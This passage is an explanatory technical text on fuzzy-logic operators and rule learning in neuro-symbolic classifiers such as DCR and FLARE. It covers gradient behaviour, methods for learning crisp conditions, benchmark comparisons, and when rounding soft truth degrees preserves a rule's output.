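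DCR uses the Kleene-Dienes version of "if the concept is relevant, then its literal holds", which takes the larger of 1 − relevance and the literal's degree. The gradient goes only to the larger one, so a small difference can lead to very different rules. Suppose a literal has degree 0.2 and lowers the degree of a label that should be true. At a relevance of 0.7, the implication has degree 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so training makes the concept less relevant, which removes it from the rule. At a relevance of 0.9, the implication has the literal's own degree of 0.2, so training changes the literal, which may negate the concept.

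### Rules about handwritten digits

In their digit experiments, van Krieken and colleagues kept the labels of only 1% of the training images and used rules to learn from the rest. One set of rules described when two images show the same digit, for example "if the first is a 0 and the second is a 0, they are the same". Another described pairs that add up to 9. The first two columns of results use one family of operators for everything, including "for all" and "if". The third changes only "and" and "or", and keeps the other operators fixed at a combination that worked well in early trials.

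| Operators | Same digit, one family | Sum of 9, one family | Sum of 9, only "and" and "or" changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 95.3% | 95.2% | 20.4% |
| Product | 96.5% | 96.1% | 20.3% |
| Łukasiewicz | 94.9% | 95.2% | 97.0% |
| Yager, p = 2 | 77.7% | 95.2% | 96.8% |
| Yager, p = 20 | 95.6% | 95.5% | 94.9% |

The product is the best single family of operators, though the researchers gave its rules ten times the weight they gave the others in the first experiment. Łukasiewicz's operators had no gradient throughout the second experiment, so the result was the same as without rules. This happened because "for all" joins a great many pairs of images into one conjunction. When a sum of logarithms was used to join the pairs instead, and Łukasiewicz's "and" only had to join two digits at a time, Łukasiewicz's "and" performed best. The minimum and the product collapsed in the same test, and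 the paper doesn't really explain why. An operator's success evidently depends on how many inputs it joins and on which operators surround it.

The best result overall was 98.0%, with both sets of rules and a mixture of operators from different families. That was below the 98.9% that another method had reached with 100 labelled images and no rules. The mixture also breaks many of the equivalences that people use to simplify formulas. This matters little if the rules are only an extra training signal that nobody reads, but it matters more if a rule is supposed to explain a decision.

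Van Krieken and colleagues recommend tuning Yager's t-norm for "and". Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tried this in FLARE in 2026, but it failed. Rules that could have had two conditions mostly shrank to one, and the number of rules that decided at least one case fell from 27.8 to 19.6. Once both conditions are false enough, Yager's formula gives exactly 0 and the gradient vanishes permanently. The result probably differs from the digit experiments because FLARE has to learn which conditions belong together, and most of the pairs it starts with are bad. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez stopped testing other t-norms systematically after this result.

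The product can also block gradients. If two conditions of a rule are completely false for every training example, neither gets a gradient, and FLARE replaces the rule with a new random one.

### A crisp choice with a borrowed gradient

FLARE's truth degrees are soft, but its choice of conditions is crisp, since each position in a rule holds exactly one condition. Rule learners train such choices using a gradient from a soft version of the model.

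Suppose a position in a banana rule must hold one of three concepts. Training has so far given "round" a share of 0.4 and "yellow" and "soft" 0.3 each. For a banana with degrees of 0.2 for "round" and 0.9 for both "yellow" and "soft", the weighted average is 0.4 · 0.2 + 0.3 · 0.9 + 0.3 · 0.9 = 0.62. The crisp choice keeps only "round", the concept with the largest share, so the value falls to 0.2.

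The simplest method, soft relaxation, trains on the average, 0.62, and picks the winning concept at the end. The training error then looks acceptable even though the finished rule is wrong. A straight-through estimator calculates the prediction with the crisp value, 0.2, so the error is visible, but uses the slope of the average to correct it. "Yellow" and "soft" are above the average and gain weight, while "round" loses weight, until the choice switches. Gradient grafting runs a crisp and a soft model side by side, measures the crisp model's error and sends it back through the soft model. A Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to the weights, so that other concepts sometimes have the largest weight, and gradually sharpens the average until it is nearly crisp.

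Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez compared these methods in a single FLARE model, on their 42 tables and on 38 tasks from the TabArena collection. The scores are macro-F1.

| How the conditions learn | 42 tables | TabArena |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-softmax | 74.3 | 69.1 |
| Straight-through, slope passed on unchanged | 73.7 | 68.7 |
| Gradient grafting | 73.6 | 68.4 |
| Straight-through, slope of the soft version | 73.0 | 68.6 |
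| No learning, random conditions | 71.2 | 66.2 |
| Straight-through, no slope for unlikely candidates | 69.8 | 66.8 |
| Soft relaxation | 65.2 | 62.2 |

Soft relaxation did worse than leaving the conditions random, and on 40 of the 42 tables it did worse than grafting. The first four methods performed similarly, and the Gumbel-softmax's advantage disappeared when the researchers averaged eight models, as FLARE normally does. They traced the advantage to a wider search. In a small model, each rule tried 7.3 conditions during training with the Gumbel-softmax and 4.6 with grafting. Averaging eight models widens the search even without the Gumbel-softmax.

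The ranking doesn't hold for every rule learner. When the researchers replaced RRL's usual grafting with a straight-through estimator, its score on the 42 tables fell from 66.8 to 31.1, and in most cases it predicted the same class for every example. DR-Net improved from 58.0 to 63.2 with grafting. NeuRules, which trains a soft model and gradually makes it crisper, did at least as well that way as with any other method. So soft training can produce good crisp rules, but the model has to become crisp before training ends, while it can still adapt.

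### Searching without a gradient

Rule learners can also search crisp rules directly, without gradients. This is easy for short rules. With 100 concepts there are 200 literals, 19,800 pairs of literals on different concepts and about 1.3 million triples. On the 42 tables, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez listed every rule with one condition and learned only the points. This scored 74.2, slightly but significantly better than the 73.6 for a model that learned 100 such rules by gradient descent.

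Their benchmark also includes three learners that search for longer rules. RIPPER adds rules one at a time to cover the examples that earlier rules missed, CORELS finds provably optimal rule lists, and CLASSY looks for a list that describes the data as briefly as possible. They scored 66.6, 65.9 and 68.6 on the 42 tables, while the published gradient-based learners ranged from 62.2 to 70.0. An ordinary decision tree, built one split at a time without revising earlier splits, scored higher than all of them. Gradient descent therefore has no general advantage on data whose columns already have a meaning. The low score of CORELS also suggests that poor search is not what limits these learners, although its lists are optimal only among lists of the same restricted form, in which the first rule that applies determines the prediction.

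For images and text, searching has a clear disadvantage because it sends no signal back to the concept predictor. The predictor must therefore learn its concepts beforehand and can't adjust them to the rule, though anyone worried about leakage may see this as an advantage.

### When rounding changes nothing

Instead of training crisp rules, one can train soft ones and round them afterwards. If the rules use only minimum, maximum and 1 − x, and no input equals exactly 0.5, rounding the inputs and then applying ordinary logic gives the same answer as calculating with degrees of truth and rounding the result.

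The proof takes one operation at a time. Call a degree high if it is above 0.5 and low if it is below.

- 1 − x is high exactly when x is low, which is how "not" works in ordinary logic.
- The minimum of two degrees is high exactly when both are high, which is how "and" works.
- The maximum is high exactly when at least one is high, which is how "or" works.

None of these operations can produce 0.5 from other values, because each returns either one of its inputs or 1 minus an input. This holds at every step, so it also holds for formulas of any length.

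The threshold has to be 0.5. If it were 0.7, "noisy" and "not noisy" would both be false for a restaurant that is noisy to degree 0.6. Even at 0.5, rounding the literals can change the result of a rule that uses the product t-norm. Two literals at 0.7 both round to true, but their product is 0.49, which rounds to false. For a product of equal literals to stay above 0.5, each must be above 0.71 if there are two and above 0.93 if there are ten. The ten concepts at 0.85 all round to true, yet their conjunction is true only to degree 0.20. With "or", the error goes the other way. Two literals at 0.3 both round to false, but their disjunction is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.51, which rounds to true.

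DCR's formula, with roles, relevances and truth degrees as its inputs, meets the conditions only because DCR doesn't use Gödel's own "if". When the condition has a truth degree of 0.4 and the conclusion 0.3, Gödel's "if" gives 0.3, which rounds to "false". But both inputs also round to "false", and "if false then false" is true in ordinary logic.

This explains why DCR's soft and rounded rules gave different labels in at most 0.02% of cases. The rate would be just as low if every number in DCR were 0.45 or 0.55, so it doesn't show that the concepts are clear-cut or that training made the rules nearly crisp. The few differences on exclusive or must come from a value of exactly 0.5 or from a step outside the rule, most likely the choice between labels.

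### Choosing a winner and merging rules

The proof covers one formula at a time, but a classifier usually compares several. If a fruit scores 0.7 for "banana" and 0.6 for "lemon", the soft model outputs "banana". After rounding, both labels are true, so they tie. Scores of 0.45 and 0.3 also tie, because both round to false. Rounding is certain to preserve the winner only if exactly one label scores above 0.5.

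Merging the rules from different inputs can change the answer even when rounding doesn't. Suppose DCR produces "banana if yellow and not round" for one fruit and "banana if soft and not round" for another. An overripe cucumber is soft, not round and not yellow. If DCR produces the first rule for it, the cucumber isn't classified as a banana. But the merged formula joins the two rules with "or", so it classifies the cucumber as a banana. DCR's tiny rounding errors apply to individual rules, so they aren't evidence that the merged formula is equally faithful.

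Weighted rules have no such guarantee, because their sums depend on every degree. In FLARE's income example, rounding all the truth degrees changes the score from 2.85 to 2.26 but not the prediction. But if a slightly older person's degree for "young" drops from 0.51 to 0.49, the soft score changes by about 0.03. With rounded degrees, the same drop switches off two rules worth 1.13 and 0.87 points and switches on one worth 0.47, so the score falls by 1.53.

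### What true-or-false concepts cost

Vemuri and colleagues compare soft concepts with concepts that are only true or false. Both models have a linear second stage, and the figures are the percentages of validation images they classified correctly.

| Dataset | Soft concepts | True-or-false concepts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 75.2 | 63.6 | 11.6 |
| Animals | 88.8 | 83.0 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.4 | 47.4 | 8.0 |

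The second model was also trained with true-or-false concepts, so it had a chance to adapt to them. Rounding the concepts of a soft model after training might reduce accuracy by more or less. The table also doesn't show how much accuracy was lost because rounding removes information about degree and how much because it reduces leakage. For the birds, Saralajew and colleagues' audit makes it likely that reduced leakage explains part of the loss.

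Degrees can carry legitimate information, however. In the Trigonometry task, the concepts A and B give only the signs of two hidden numbers, and when those signs differ, they don't determine the sign of the sum. The task's designers intended it to be unsolvable with true-or-false concepts, and no fixed rule over such concepts can be right more than 75% of the time.

Two soft rules can always tell whether two numbers add up to more than 0. The rules are "yes if A and B" and "no if not A and not B", where "and" takes the minimum and the rule with the higher score gives the answer. Suppose the numbers are 3 and −1, and a sigmoid turns them into degrees of truth of 0.95 for A and 0.27 for B. "Yes" then scores min(0.95, 0.27) = 0.27 and "no" scores min(0.05, 0.73) = 0.05, so the answer is "yes", which is correct because the sum is 2. In general, "yes" wins exactly when the two degrees add up to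 more than 1, and with a sigmoid that happens exactly when the two numbers add up to more than 0. If the degrees in this example are rounded to 1 and 0, both rules score 0 and neither gives an answer.

The example depends on scores that rise steadily with the hidden numbers. Training on concept labels that are only "positive" or "not positive" doesn't reward a network for producing such scores, so a real concept predictor would produce them only by chance.

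### Checking a soft rule as if it were crisp

The main benefit of rounding is that people can check the result, since ten rounded concepts have only 1,024 combinations and a program can go through all of them. Soft concepts have infinitely many, but for a fixed rule that uses minimum, maximum and 1 − x, the proof above shows that the 1,024 cases are enough to check which side of 0.5 each label falls on. If nothing round is a banana in those cases, then no fruit with more than 0.5 for "round" can score more than 0.5 for "banana". Designers can therefore keep the degrees for training and for showing how close a decision was, and still check the rule this way.

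When a conjunction is computed with the product, one false literal still guarantees a score below 0.5, because a product is never higher than its lowest factor. But the score can also fall below 0.5 when every literal is true after rounding. A fruit with 0.7 for both "yellow" and "not round" meets every condition of the rounded banana rule, yet its product is 0.49. A hospital that had verified on the rounded rule that the alarm sounds whenever both signs are present could find the alarm silent for a patient who has both signs to degree 0.7.
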